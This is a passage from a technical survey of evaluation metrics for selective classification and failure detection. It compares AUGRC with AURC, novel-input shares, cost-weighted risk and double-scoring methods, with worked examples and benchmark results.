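The comparison of ConfidNet with dropout softmax left a trade-off between 1.4 points of AUROC and 2.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. The AUGRC supplies an exchange rate. Its slope with respect to AUROC<sub>f</sub> is −acc(1 − acc), and its slope with respect to accuracy is

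$$2\,\text{AUROC}_f\,\text{acc} - \text{acc} - \text{AUROC}_f$$

Both are negative between the extremes, so improving either accuracy or AUROC<sub>f</sub> always lowers the AUGRC. Near the values for these two methods, one point of accuracy lowers it about as much as 1.6 points of AUROC<sub>f</sub>. Dropout softmax's lead in accuracy is therefore equivalent to about 3.6 points of AUROC<sub>f</sub>, which outweighs the 1.4 points by which it trails ConfidNet. Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC × 1000 of 53.1 for dropout softmax and 57.5 for ConfidNet. The formula gives 53.1 and 57.4 from the accuracy and AUROC figures published earlier.

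AURC ranked the two methods in the same order. The exchange rate follows from giving every coverage equal weight and changes with the classifier, so it isn't a universal measure of what accuracy is worth.

The AUGRC also correctly penalizes the retrained ape and bear classifier for its extra mistake on the distant bear, which raised the pooled AUROC from 0.78 to 1.00. The AUGRC worsens from 0.181 to 0.222 because there are now four failures instead of three among the six photographs in that example. The two shifted photographs are not included.

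### The weight of each failure

A failure at rank $t^*$ adds $1/N$ to the generalized risk at every step from $t^*$ to $N$. That is $N-t^*+1$ steps, so averaging over all $N$ steps gives the failure a weight of

$$\frac{N-t^*+1}{N^2}$$

In their appendix, Traub and colleagues write $N-t^*-1$ in the numerator. This must be a slip, because it would give a failure at the last rank a negative weight, and adding such a failure would improve the result.

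Joining the points of the curve with straight lines instead of adding up rectangles changes the numerator to $N-t^*+\tfrac{1}{2}$. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, uses this version, which agrees exactly with the formula based on accuracy and AUROC<sub>f</sub>. The rectangles add $r/(2N)$, where $r$ is the failure rate. Kuboyama points out that this difference can change a comparison, although with thousands of test inputs it can only affect near ties.

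For ten predictions, the weights with straight lines fall evenly from 0.095 at rank 1 to 0.005 at rank 10. A failure at rank 1 counts 1.7 times as much as one at rank 5, compared with 3.5 times in the AURC. Adding a third ordering to the two from the earlier example gives:

| Ranks of the two failures | AUROC<sub>f</sub> | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.10 |
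| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.11 |

With failures at ranks 4 and 6, a correct prediction scores higher than a failure in only 7 of the 16 pairs. This ranking is worse than in the other two cases, so the AUGRC is higher. However, the AURC is little more than half its value with failures at ranks 1 and 10, because the top three predictions are correct.

The difference is larger in a big test set. In the population form that Zhou and colleagues derived, a failure with confidence rank $G$ has a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$ in the AURC. Its weight in the AUGRC is simply $G$. The AURC weights average 1 and the AUGRC weights average 1/2, so this table doubles the latter to make them comparable:

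| Position of the failure | AURC weight | Twice the AUGRC weight |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Edge of the most confident 10% | 2.3 | 1.80 |
| Edge of the most confident 1% | 4.6 | 1.98 |
| Edge of the most confident 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.00 |

Among the most confident tenth of predictions, the order hardly affects the AUGRC, but it can triple a failure's weight in the AURC.

Tied scores also cause less trouble for the AUGRC than for the AURC. Kuboyama gives every prediction in a tied group the average weight of the ranks it occupies, which is the same as averaging over all possible orders. Joining the ends of the group with a straight line gives the same result, because the expected number of accepted failures grows at a constant rate as tied predictions are accepted. In the earlier example of a score with only two values, the AURC ranged from 0.05 to 0.10, depending on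 how the program handled ties. Straight lines and random tie-breaking both give an AUGRC of 0.05. Rectangles that accept the whole group at once would still give 0.10, so a program has to avoid them.

### Earlier versions of the same curve

The generalized risk curve was in use before it had that name. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) used error-retention curves in *Shifts*, a collection of weather, translation and driving data. An error-retention curve plots the average error over the whole dataset as the model's predictions are replaced with the true answers, starting with the least confident. In classification, a replaced prediction has no error, so the average is the share of all inputs that are both retained and wrong. This share is the generalized risk, as Traub and colleagues acknowledge.

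In this version, if a person handles every rejected input correctly, the AUGRC is the combined error rate of the person and the classifier, averaged over the share of inputs the person handles. A radiologist would make some mistakes, so the actual combined error rate would be higher.

Malinin and colleagues worried that the area under this curve can depend more on the accuracy of the predictions than on the quality of the uncertainty estimates, especially when most errors are of similar size. So they added a second measure, the F1-AUC. F1 combines the share of accepted predictions that are acceptable with the share of acceptable predictions that the system accepts. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) kept both measures.

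Traub and colleagues show that the F1-AUC falls as accuracy rises above about 56%, even when the ranking is perfect. By their formula, a classifier that is always right gets 0.61, while one that is right 56% of the time gets about 0.71. This happens because the system must reject most correct predictions at low coverage, and a more accurate classifier has more of them to reject.

The SELE score, which Franc and colleagues introduced in 2023, is even closer to the AUGRC. It has the same linear weights and equals the AUGRC computed with rectangles. For example, both are 0.2 if only the most confident of five predictions is wrong. Franc and colleagues proposed the score as an approximation to the AURC, but it estimates a different quantity, which explains why Zhou and colleagues found that it stayed well below the AURC even on large batches.

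### The ranking study

To test whether the choice of area matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on the six FD-Shifts datasets. The scores included the softmax baseline, the highest logit, ConfidNet, and several based on dropout or on DeepGamblers, the training method with its own score for abstaining. For the familiar test images, they ranked the scores by each area and averaged the ranks over 500 resampled test sets. The top three scores changed with the choice of area on five of the six datasets.

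That headline result probably overstates the effect. The main comparison selects training settings on the validation data separately for each measure, so some of the changes come from comparing different classifiers. A fairer comparison in the appendix uses the same settings for both measures and ranks the scores on the original test images. The three best scores are the same on four datasets and differ only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN, dropout softmax moves from fourth place to second, but its AUGRC × 1000 is 3.40, nearly tied with the 3.41 of the scores it overtakes.

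One of the jumps that disappears is on BREEDS, where a DeepGamblers score ranks seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC when the settings for each ranking are selected using its own measure. With settings selected using AUGRC, the score ties for first by AURC. This is a single case, but it suggests that a few confident failures in the validation data can make AURC unreliable for choosing settings, even when the goal is to minimise AURC.

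The ranking changes more on CIFAR-10. The DeepGamblers abstention score is eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while dropout entropy, which measures how widely the averaged class probabilities spread, is fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. This is the pair in which DeepGamblers had better accuracy and AUROC but a worse AURC because of a handful of confident errors. With 9,000 test images, a failure at rank 1 adds about 1.1 to AURC × 1000 but only 0.11 to AUGRC × 1000, while both totals are around 5 for these methods.

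The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the classifier may not have been wrong about some of them. If a measure gives these images enough weight to decide the comparison, it mostly tests the quality of the labels. Correcting or removing them would help with either measure, but the AUGRC is much safer if the evaluator hasn't checked the images.

### One classifier, one order

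With a fixed classifier and test set, accuracy is the same for every confidence score. The AUGRC then depends only on AUROC<sub>f</sub> and decreases linearly as AUROC<sub>f</sub> rises, so the two measures rank the scores identically.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. They compared two confidence scores for the same list of candidates: the top candidate's own score and its margin over the runner-up. They considered using the AUGRC to check their AUROC results, but concluded that it couldn't be an independent check. The formula matched their measured areas to within 0.00001.

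Their figures also show how a large difference between two scores can look small in the AUGRC. For Exomiser, a tool that ranks candidate genes by a patient's symptoms, the AUGRC on very rare diseases was 0.407 with the margin and 0.447 with the top score. The tool's first suggestion was right in only 13.3% of these cases, so a random score would get about 0.434. The margin is clearly useful, with an implied AUROC of about 0.73, and the top score is worse than random, at about 0.38.

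Most comparisons in the earlier discussion of separate AUROCs used a fixed classifier. Methods A and B in the worked example have pooled AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.892 and AUGRCs of 0.205 and 0.206, so both metrics rank A ahead of B. The two metrics also agree on the ranking of Energy and the softmax baseline. For such comparisons, the pooled AUROC is enough, and it is easier to interpret. The AUGRC adds information when the methods change the classifier's predictions, as DeepGamblers and dropout softmax do. The AURC, by contrast, can rank scores differently from the pooled AUROC even when the classifier is fixed.

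Comparing classifiers by AUGRC can require many labels, even when the classifiers are fixed. To choose between them by accuracy, an evaluator only needs labels for the inputs on which they disagree. Inputs on which they agree can also affect the choice by AUGRC, because a shared mistake adds more to the AUGRC of whichever system ranks it higher. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons across nine datasets, labels for the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy but none by AUGRC. Even an evaluator who knew in advance which labels would be most informative would have needed an average of 56–57% of the labels to choose by AUGRC.

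Another of Kuboyama's tests compared confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers. Finding the score with the best AUGRC took 68% to 91% of the 10,000 labels, while finding one within 0.0005 of the best took 50% to 67%. The evaluator can stop once the remaining labels can't change the winner, because the weights depend only on the confidence ranks and are known before labelling starts.

### Whether confident errors should count for more

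Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered the AUGRC for Android malware detectors but chose excess AURC instead, because they wanted to emphasise high-confidence errors more than the AUGRC's linear weights do. For example, no analyst will look at a malicious app that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. They also note that two systems can have the same AUROC<sub>f</sub> but very different numbers of confident errors, and the AUGRC can't distinguish such systems if their accuracy is also the same.

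The choice of measure made little difference to Herzog and colleagues' results. Across the detectors, the rankings by the two measures had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Excess AURC also fits their simulated deployment less well than their argument implies. Analysts in the simulation review about 400 apps a month, on average 11.7% of those that arrive, so the system accepts roughly 88%. At that coverage, an error at rank 1 and an error at the median are both accepted without review. Excess AURC penalizes the first much more because it also counts thresholds at which the system would accept only a small fraction of apps. Herzog and colleagues also report other measures at the actual review quota, which are closer to what an analyst would experience.

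For a user who sees only accepted predictions, whether AURC is the better choice depends on how the average treats the different thresholds, even though selective risk describes exactly those predictions. In the ten-prediction example, accepting one prediction, then two, and so on up to ten makes 55 acceptances in all. Of these, 11 are failures whether the two failures are at ranks 1 and 10 or at ranks 5 and 6, so the two orderings are equally good if every accepted prediction counts equally. In a large test set, the share of failures among all these acceptances is twice the AUGRC. AURC differs because it gives the threshold that accepts one prediction as much influence as the one that accepts ten.

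There may still be good reasons to penalize confident errors more heavily. Doctors might check a label less carefully when the system displays 99% confidence than when it displays 80%. But that doesn't imply AURC's logarithmic weights, which depend on rank and would be the same if the system displayed no confidence scores. An evaluator who knows that confident errors do more harm can assign them a larger loss and still use the AUGRC.

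Reporting both areas takes almost no extra computation, because the slow step in both calculations is sorting the same list of scores. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both for a system that passes uncertain scans to a radiologist. If the better method differs between the two areas, the cause is often a few very confident failures, which an evaluator can inspect by hand.

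### Coverages that nobody uses

Like the AURC, the AUGRC includes coverages that nobody would use. This could matter in an example from Jiang and colleagues, who used keyword matching to link disease names in medical abstracts to a reference list. Over the whole curve, the margin was the better confidence score, with an AUGRC of 0.102 against 0.113 for the top score. When the system accepted only the most confident 10% of its links, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher with the top score, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero.

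Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages or levels of risk are known to be irrelevant. It would include only the relevant part of the curve, like the partial AUROC that researchers already use elsewhere. They mention the idea briefly in their conclusion and don't test it.

Only coverages from 90% to 100% matter for the hospital that can send a tenth of its scans to a radiologist. Averaged over that range, the generalized risk in the ten-prediction example is 0.15 with failures at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.20 with failures at ranks 5 and 6. The full AUGRC is the same in both cases, while AURC is about twice as high in the first. For this hospital, a failure at rank 1 is no worse than one at rank 5, because the system accepts both at these coverages. Only the failure at rank 10 could be sent to the radiologist.

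The partial area therefore excludes the irrelevant coverages, but it is less suitable for anyone who wants confident errors to count for more. Evaluators also have to choose the coverage range, and they should do so before looking at the results, since different ranges can favour different methods. The range has to suit the test set as well. If half of the inputs are novel, a system that accepts 90% of all inputs has a generalized risk of at least 40%, however good its confidence score is.

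## Choosing the share of novel inputs and the cost of each failure

The novel share is the proportion of novel inputs in a test set. It limits how good any result can look, and it can also decide which method wins. In the earlier comparison of two invented methods, A was better at detecting misclassified inputs, and B was slightly better at detecting novel ones. With 200 misclassified inputs, A's advantage in the pooled AUROC is worth 200 × (0.88 − 0.75) = 26, while B gains 0.02 for every novel input. The two balance at 1,300 novel inputs. A leads below that number and B leads above it:

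| Novel inputs (with 1,000 familiar) | Novel share | Pooled AUROC, A | Pooled AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.880 | 0.750 |
| 111 | 10% | 0.887 | 0.811 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| 1,300 | 57% | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| 4,000 | 80% | 0.899 | 0.912 |

The two methods' AUGRC curves cross at the same point, because both methods score the same predictions. The crossover occurs at 6.5 novel inputs per misclassified one, so the novel share at which it occurs also depends on the classifier's error rate. If the classifier were wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and the win rates stayed the same, B would start to outperform the other method at a novel share of 25%.

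Every score that pools the two kinds of failure contains a novel share, whether or not anyone chose it.

### A mixture with two parameters

Xia and Bouganis make this assumption explicit. In their setting, a share α of the inputs is familiar and the remaining 1 − α is novel. Accepting an input then has a cost:

| Accepted input | Cost |
|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0 |
| Misclassified input | β |
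| Novel input | 1 − β |

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. Selective risk becomes the average cost of the accepted inputs. Setting β = 0.5 counts the two kinds of failure equally, which halves the usual selective risk but leaves the rankings unchanged. Kim and colleagues use equal costs in their benchmarks and don't report α, but their dataset sizes imply values of 0.12 and 0.22.

Xia and Bouganis point out that a practitioner can choose β freely but has no control over α and probably knows little about it. They therefore tested how the rankings change with each parameter, holding the other at 0.5. They drew different numbers of novel images from their pooled datasets and averaged the results over five training runs. The softmax baseline did best when α or β was close to 1, where misclassified inputs account for most of the risk. As either parameter fell, the other methods improved relative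 to the baseline, and some outperformed it.

The type of novel image also mattered. The researchers sorted most of their novel datasets by eye into a "close" group, such as nature photographs and everyday objects, and a "far" group of textures, medical images and random noise. Energy, the score computed from the size of the logits, clearly beat the baseline on the far group when novel images were common, but did worse than the baseline on the close group at every share of novel images.

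The published averages are enough to estimate the share of novel inputs at which Energy overtakes the baseline on each dataset, if both kinds of failure are equally bad. In the last column, the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions, and Energy is ahead when it accepts fewer failures than the baseline.

| Novel images | Novel share at which Energy takes the lead, by pooled AUROC | The same, at the 95% threshold |
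|---|---|---|
| Near ImageNet-200 | never | never |
| iNaturalist | never | 69% |
| Caltech-45 | 61% | 45% |
| Textures | 39% | 19% |
| Tissue samples | 27% | 12% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 60% | 30% |

Even a carefully chosen novel share doesn't determine which method is better, because the ranking also depends on the dataset and the metric. At a share of 40%, Energy is better for tissue samples but worse for images from Near ImageNet-200. Averaged over the nine datasets, it does worse by pooled AUROC but better at the 95% threshold.

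### Selective risk with unequal costs

If β isn't 0.5, a system can improve its selective risk by accepting another failure. Selective risk is an average over accepted inputs, so accepting a failure that costs less than the current average lowers it. Suppose a system accepts 77 correct predictions, 10 misclassified inputs and 33 novel ones, and β is 0.1. The total cost is 10 × 0.1 + 33 × 0.9 = 30.7, or 0.2558 per accepted input. If the system accepts one more misclassified input, the average falls to 0.2545.

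This can't happen when all failures have equal costs, because no failure then costs less than the average. It also can't happen with generalized risk, whatever the costs, because generalized risk divides the total cost by the number of all inputs, so an extra failure can only increase it.

The difference is large enough to affect a real comparison. With equal numbers of familiar and iNaturalist images and a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, Energy has lower selective risk than the softmax baseline when β is below 0.39, but lower generalized risk only when β is below 0.31. Between those values, Energy has lower selective risk only because it accepts more wrong predictions, whose low cost brings down the average.

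### Novel shares set by dataset sizes

In FD-Shifts, the novel share depends on how many images each dataset happens to contain. One test uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as the novel data. It starts with 9,000 familiar images, of which the softmax baseline's classifier labels 94.35% correctly. The benchmark removes the misclassified ones, leaving about 8,490, and then adds all 26,032 house numbers. The "accuracy" on this test set is 8,490 / 34,522 = 24.6%, and the novel share is 75.4%.

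Swapping the two datasets changes the novel share to 29%, because a house-number classifier keeps about 24,050 correctly classified images and CIFAR-10 supplies only 10,000 novel ones. Jaeger and colleagues don't offer either share as an estimate of what a deployed system would encounter.

The novel share also makes results from different columns hard to compare. These are the softmax baseline's results for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The AUGRC figures come from Traub and colleagues, and the AUROC between correct predictions and novel images follows from them:

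| Novel images | Number | Novel share | AUGRC × 1000 | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 54% | 166 | 92% |
| House numbers | 26,032 | 75% | 291 | 96% |

The baseline separates house numbers from correct predictions better than it separates CIFAR-100 images, but its AUGRC is much worse on house numbers because there are more of them. A reader who looks only at AUGRC could easily conclude, wrongly, that house numbers are harder to detect.

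### The floor under the AUGRC

The best (lowest) possible AUGRC is half the square of the failure rate. With 75.4% failures, it is 0.754² / 2, or about 284 after multiplying by 1,000. Random confidence scores would give about 377. The methods that Traub and colleagues tested score between 287 and 302, so the worst result is only about 5% higher than the best. Nearly all of each result is the minimum of 284, which no confidence score could reduce.

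The floor accounts for about a third of the softmax baseline's result on the familiar CIFAR-10 images alone (about 1.6 of 4.93), compared with 98% in the test with house numbers.

Subtracting 284 from the raw scores of 287 and 302 leaves about 3 for the best methods and 18 for the worst, which reflects the difference between them more fairly than the raw scores do. Dividing these remainders by acc × (1 − acc), about 0.185 here, gives 1 − AUROC, so the implied AUROCs range from about 98% down to 90%. A system with an AUROC of 90% ranks a novel image above a correct prediction about five times as often as one with 98%.

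The floor differs slightly between methods because it depends on the classifier's accuracy. DeepGamblers, one of the best methods on this test, made 446 errors on the familiar images in the earlier example, compared with about 510 for the baseline's classifier. Its own floor would be about 283 and its remainder closer to 4 than to 3, a difference that matters this near the floor.

The evaluator therefore has to decide which floor to subtract. Subtracting each method's own floor removes most of the credit a more accurate classifier gets for its accuracy, which is the objection Jaeger and colleagues raised to excess AURC. Subtracting the baseline's floor from every result keeps that credit, because it moves only the zero point and leaves the differences between results unchanged.

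Using fewer novel images also helps. At a novel share of 10%, the floor would be 5, and methods with AUROCs of 98% and 90% would get about 7 and 14. The methods' ranking ability would be unchanged, but one result would be about twice the other.

### The order among failures

When each failure counts as 1, the order among failures does not affect the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues allow other error functions, so an evaluator can replace the 1 with a cost $c_M$ for misclassified inputs and $c_O$ for novel ones, which makes the AUGRC depend on that order.

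The argument with two random inputs shows why. Draw one input, and use the score of a second as the threshold. Let $p_M$ and $p_O$ be the shares of misclassified and novel inputs in the whole test set. If one of the two draws is misclassified and the other is novel, the pair contributes

$$p_M\,p_O\left[c_M\,a_{MO} + c_O\,(1-a_{MO})\right]$$

where $a_{MO}$ is again the win rate of misclassified inputs over novel ones. If the costs are equal, $a_{MO}$ cancels out. If novel inputs cost more, a higher $a_{MO}$ lowers the total, because a threshold that lets some failures through will let through the cheaper ones first.

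For methods A and B, with 800 correct predictions, 200 misclassified inputs and 1,000 novel inputs, the AUGRC with costs is:

| Cost of a misclassified input | Cost of a novel input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.205 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.261 |

B now wins by 0.018 when novel inputs cost twice as much as misclassified ones, and 0.015 of that comes from ranking misclassified inputs above novel ones. That ranking has some value here, but it has none when the costs are equal, and it counts against B when misclassified inputs cost more.

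Doubling the cost of novel inputs therefore has a different effect from doubling their number. With 2,000 novel inputs and equal costs, B would lead by only about 0.001. The two changes have the same effect on a pooled AUROC that weights each win rate by both cost and number, but that measure doesn't depend on the order among failures, so it leaves out most of B's advantage.

### What AURC can't distinguish

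*UtilityBench* proves that two systems have the same AURC if their errors differ only in cost. AURC depends only on which ranks hold errors, so both systems have the same selective risks and therefore the same area. Their excess AURC is also the same, because they have the same best attainable value.

Suppose two systems each make ten predictions, with failures at ranks 1 and 5. One failure costs 1 and the other costs 10. The first system is more confident in the cheap failure, and the second is more confident in the expensive one:

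| | Cheap failure ranked first | Expensive failure ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| AUGRC with plain failure labels | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| AUGRC with costs | 0.645 | 1.005 |

Without costs, AURC can even give the more harmful system the better (lower) score. If one system's only failure costs 1 and is at rank 1, its AURC is 0.293. If the other system's only failure costs 10 and is at rank 5, its AURC is 0.085. With costs included, the AUGRC is 0.095 for the first system and 0.55 for the second.

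*UtilityBench* argues that multiplying each error by its cost in AURC isn't enough, because correct predictions still get no credit. Its example compares an answer that is 10% likely to be right, where an error costs 0.1, with one that is 90% likely to be right, where an error costs 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the best ranking under this measure puts the probably wrong answer first. The same objection applies to AUGRC with costs, which also favours low expected cost and gives no credit for correct predictions.

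The paper's own measure, UtilityAUC, adds 1 for a correct answer or for declining a question that has no answer. It subtracts a question-specific amount for a wrong answer and, by default, 2 for declining an answerable question. Its weights fall with rank exactly as they do in the AUGRC with straight lines, so the two measures differ mainly in the value they assign to each outcome.

*UtilityBench* applies this to 20 language models and 15,000 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.823 against 0.730. Gemini declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%. Most of the reported results are based only on whether a model answered or declined, without a finer confidence score, so they measure when models decline more than how well models rank their answers.

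The penalties this benchmark assigns to errors are also uncertain. Several language models judged which errors would do the most and least harm, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking by 25 human annotators on a sample of 1,500 questions. The order of the 20 models was fairly stable when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal varied from 0.5 to 4, but it changed noticeably at 8 and substantially at 16 and above. Half of the questions are unanswerable by design, and that share is also an assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably do better on a benchmark with fewer of them.

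### Reporting results at several shares

The most direct alternative to choosing one novel share is to plot each method's result over a range of shares. Plotting the pooled AUROC requires only the two win rates, $a_{CM}$ and $a_{CO}$, and the classifier's error rate. The formula then gives the AUGRC with equal costs, but the AURC has to be recalculated from the individual scores for each share.

Xia and Bouganis obtained different shares by sampling different numbers of images. An evaluator can also keep every image and weight the novel ones. For a novel share of 10% with 8,490 correct predictions and 26,032 house-number images, each house-number image would get a weight of 0.036. Weighting avoids the noise from discarding images at random, but a large weight can't make up for a small sample. If 100 novel images are weighted to form 90% of a test set, the result for that 90% still comes from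 only 100 images.

Often no method is best across the whole plot. If two lines cross, readers need to know roughly what share of their own inputs will be novel to choose between the methods. Authors can also show only the part of the range that favours their method, unless they fix the range in advance. Each type of novel image also gives a different set of lines, so a benchmark with 13 scores and several novel datasets soon produces too many plots to read.

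### Fixed operating points

Another option is to report how many failures of each kind pass a fixed threshold, as Averly and Chao do. An evaluator can set the threshold on familiar images alone, so neither it nor the two acceptance rates depend on the novel share. For the average of the nine novel datasets, Xia and Bouganis report:

| At the 95% threshold | Misclassified inputs accepted | Novel inputs accepted |
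|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |

Readers can combine these rates with their own share of novel inputs and their own failure costs. If they expect 1,000 familiar inputs and 100 novel ones, the baseline lets through about 99 misclassified inputs and 43 novel ones, compared with 133 and 35 for Energy. The baseline is better unless letting through a novel input costs more than about four times as much as letting through a misclassified one.

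Combining the rates into one selective risk, as Xia and Bouganis also do, makes the result depend on α and β again. Reporting the rates separately avoids this but does not produce a single ranking.

The result also describes only one threshold. Traub and colleagues compare this to judging an ordinary classifier by its sensitivity at one specificity, which they say can be highly misleading about how well it performs in general. In the earlier table, Energy's average crossover was a novel share of 30% at this threshold but 60% by pooled AUROC, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as that of share.

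### A formulation without a novel share

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, keep a single number to minimise but measure familiar and novel inputs separately:

$$(1-c)\,R_{\text{fam}} + c\,P_{\text{nov}}(\text{accepted}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{fam}}(\text{accepted}) \ge t$$

Here $R_{\text{fam}}$ is the selective risk on familiar inputs alone, $c$ is the relative cost of accepting a novel input, and $t$ is the smallest share of familiar inputs that the system may accept. (They write $c$ as α, but this α is unrelated to the one in Xia and Bouganis.) In one experiment they set $c$ to 0.5 and $t$ to 90%.

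Every quantity in this formula is a rate within one of the two groups, so adding more house numbers to a test set wouldn't change the expected result. Franc and colleagues count this as an advantage because the novel share is unknown in practice and often changes over time. Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the system may reject, so the same limit is stricter when more of the inputs are novel.

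The cost $c$ is harder to choose than it looks, though. Suppose the two kinds of failure do equal harm and the system accepts exactly a share $t$ of familiar inputs. For a novel share π, the number of silent failures per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,t\,R_{\text{fam}} + \pi\,P_{\text{nov}}(\text{accepted})$$

This has the same minimum as the formula above if

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)\,t}$$

With $t$ at 90%, setting $c$ to 0.5 is therefore equivalent to assuming that 47% of inputs are novel. Someone who expects 5% novel inputs and wants to minimise the number of silent failures should set $c$ to about 0.055. The formulation keeps arbitrary dataset sizes from affecting the result, but an evaluator who wants $c$ to reflect actual harm still needs to estimate the novel share.

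The limit on acceptance also has a drawback, because it counts misclassified inputs among the familiar inputs the system should accept. The main network that Xia and Bouganis tested, a ResNet-50, misclassified 19% of familiar images. A system that must accept 90% of familiar images therefore has to accept some wrong predictions, and even a perfect confidence score would leave a selective risk of 10%. Applying the limit only to correct predictions, as the 95% threshold does, avoids this problem, but the same percentage then represents different numbers of correct predictions if two methods use different classifiers.

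## Scoring systems that use two confidence scores

The softmax baseline is better at catching wrong predictions, and Energy is often better at catching novel inputs. Li and colleagues propose using two scores together: a novelty score, which should be higher for familiar inputs than for novel ones, and a correctness score, which should be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The system accepts a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold.

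### An example with seven photographs

Three of these photographs come from the earlier comparison of Energy with the softmax baseline. The other four also have invented logits.

| Photograph | Logits (ape, bear) | Softmax baseline | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape in plain view, labelled "ape" | 4, 1 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| Bear in plain view, labelled "bear" | 0.5, 4 | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Distant bear, labelled "bear" | 1, 3 | 0.88 | 3.13 |
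| Ape in deep shade, labelled "bear" | 3.6, 4 | 0.60 | 4.51 |
| Bear against the sun, labelled "ape" | 3.5, 3 | 0.62 | 3.97 |
| Street sign, labelled "ape" | 1, −2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Meerkat, labelled "bear" | −1, 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.58 |

A threshold on the softmax baseline must be 0.88 or lower to accept all three correct predictions, but it then also accepts the street sign and the meerkat. A threshold on Energy must be 3.13 or lower to accept all three, but it then also accepts both mislabelled animals. Requiring at least 0.80 on the softmax baseline and at least 3 on Energy accepts only the three correct predictions.

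### DS-F1 and DS-AURC

Li and colleagues sort the outcomes as follows:

- A true accept is a familiar input that the system accepts and the classifier labels correctly.
- A false accept is any accepted failure, whether misclassified or novel.
- A false reject is any familiar input that isn't a true accept, either because the system rejects it or because its label is wrong.

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are true accepts, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that are. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to

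$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true accepts}}{\text{accepted inputs} + \text{familiar inputs}}$$

DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches. In the example, the best F1 is 0.60 with either score alone and 0.75 with both.

The two thresholds in the example make no mistakes, but their F1 is below 1. A misclassified input counts as a false reject even when the system rightly rejects it, so recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs (acc), which is 3/5 here. The highest possible DS-F1 is 2 × acc / (1 + acc). At 77.3% accuracy, that maximum is 87.2 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

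DS-AURC covers the whole range of thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of familiar inputs but different numbers of failures, so the program divides coverage into bins, keeps the lowest selective risk in each bin and computes the area under the resulting curve. With three of the five familiar photographs accepted, the lowest selective risk is 2/5 for the softmax baseline, 1/3 for Energy and 0 for the pair of scores.

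The paper's introduction incorrectly describes DS-AURC as "lower bounded" by the ordinary AURC, which would make DS-AURC the larger of the two. DS-AURC takes a minimum, so it should be lower than or equal to the AURC of either score, as the paper's later sections state.

### Results on OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* (2022) is a benchmark for novelty detection that provides near and far novel datasets for each familiar one. Li and colleagues used its CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tests. They kept the softmax baseline as the correctness score and paired it with 12 novelty detectors and with six versions of earlier methods that already combine two scores, including SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis proposed. The table gives AURC × 1000 for single scores and DS-AURC × 1000 for pairs:

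| Test | Softmax baseline alone | Best single score | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near novel | 202.6 | 198.5 (SIRC) | 196.5 (softmax and SIRC) |
| CIFAR-100, far novel | 368.1 | 336.0 (ReAct) | 313.1 (softmax and Gram) |
| ImageNet, near novel | 241.4 | 241.4 (softmax) | 226.2 (softmax and Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, far novel | 98.2 | 93.0 (KLM) | 77.3 (softmax and Mahalanobis) |

The best pair improves on the best single score by 7% and 17% on far novel inputs, but by only 1% and 6% on near ones. Gram, which uses correlations between a network's internal features, has the worst AURC on the far CIFAR-100 test when used alone. A second score can evidently help even if it ranks failures badly by itself, as long as it removes some novel inputs that the softmax baseline misses.

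The gains in F1 are much smaller. The best pair beats the best single score by 1.1 points on far novel inputs for CIFAR-100, and by less than 0.3 in the other three tests.

These small differences are easier to judge against the F1 of a system that accepts every image. The near test for ImageNet averages results over two novel datasets, one with 49,000 images and one with 5,879. OpenOOD sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 familiar images for validation, according to *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which leaves 45,000 for testing. With the classifier's accuracy of 81.79%, accepting every image gives an F1 of 53.0 on the larger dataset and 76.8 on the smaller, or 64.87 on average. Gram and GradNorm, used alone, are also reported at 64.87, so their best thresholds reject practically nothing. A perfect system would get 90.0. The softmax baseline gets 70.55,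 less than a quarter of the way from 64.87 to 90.0, and the best pair adds only 0.15 to that.

### SURE+

Li and colleagues also propose SURE+, a way of training the classifier itself. It has four main parts:

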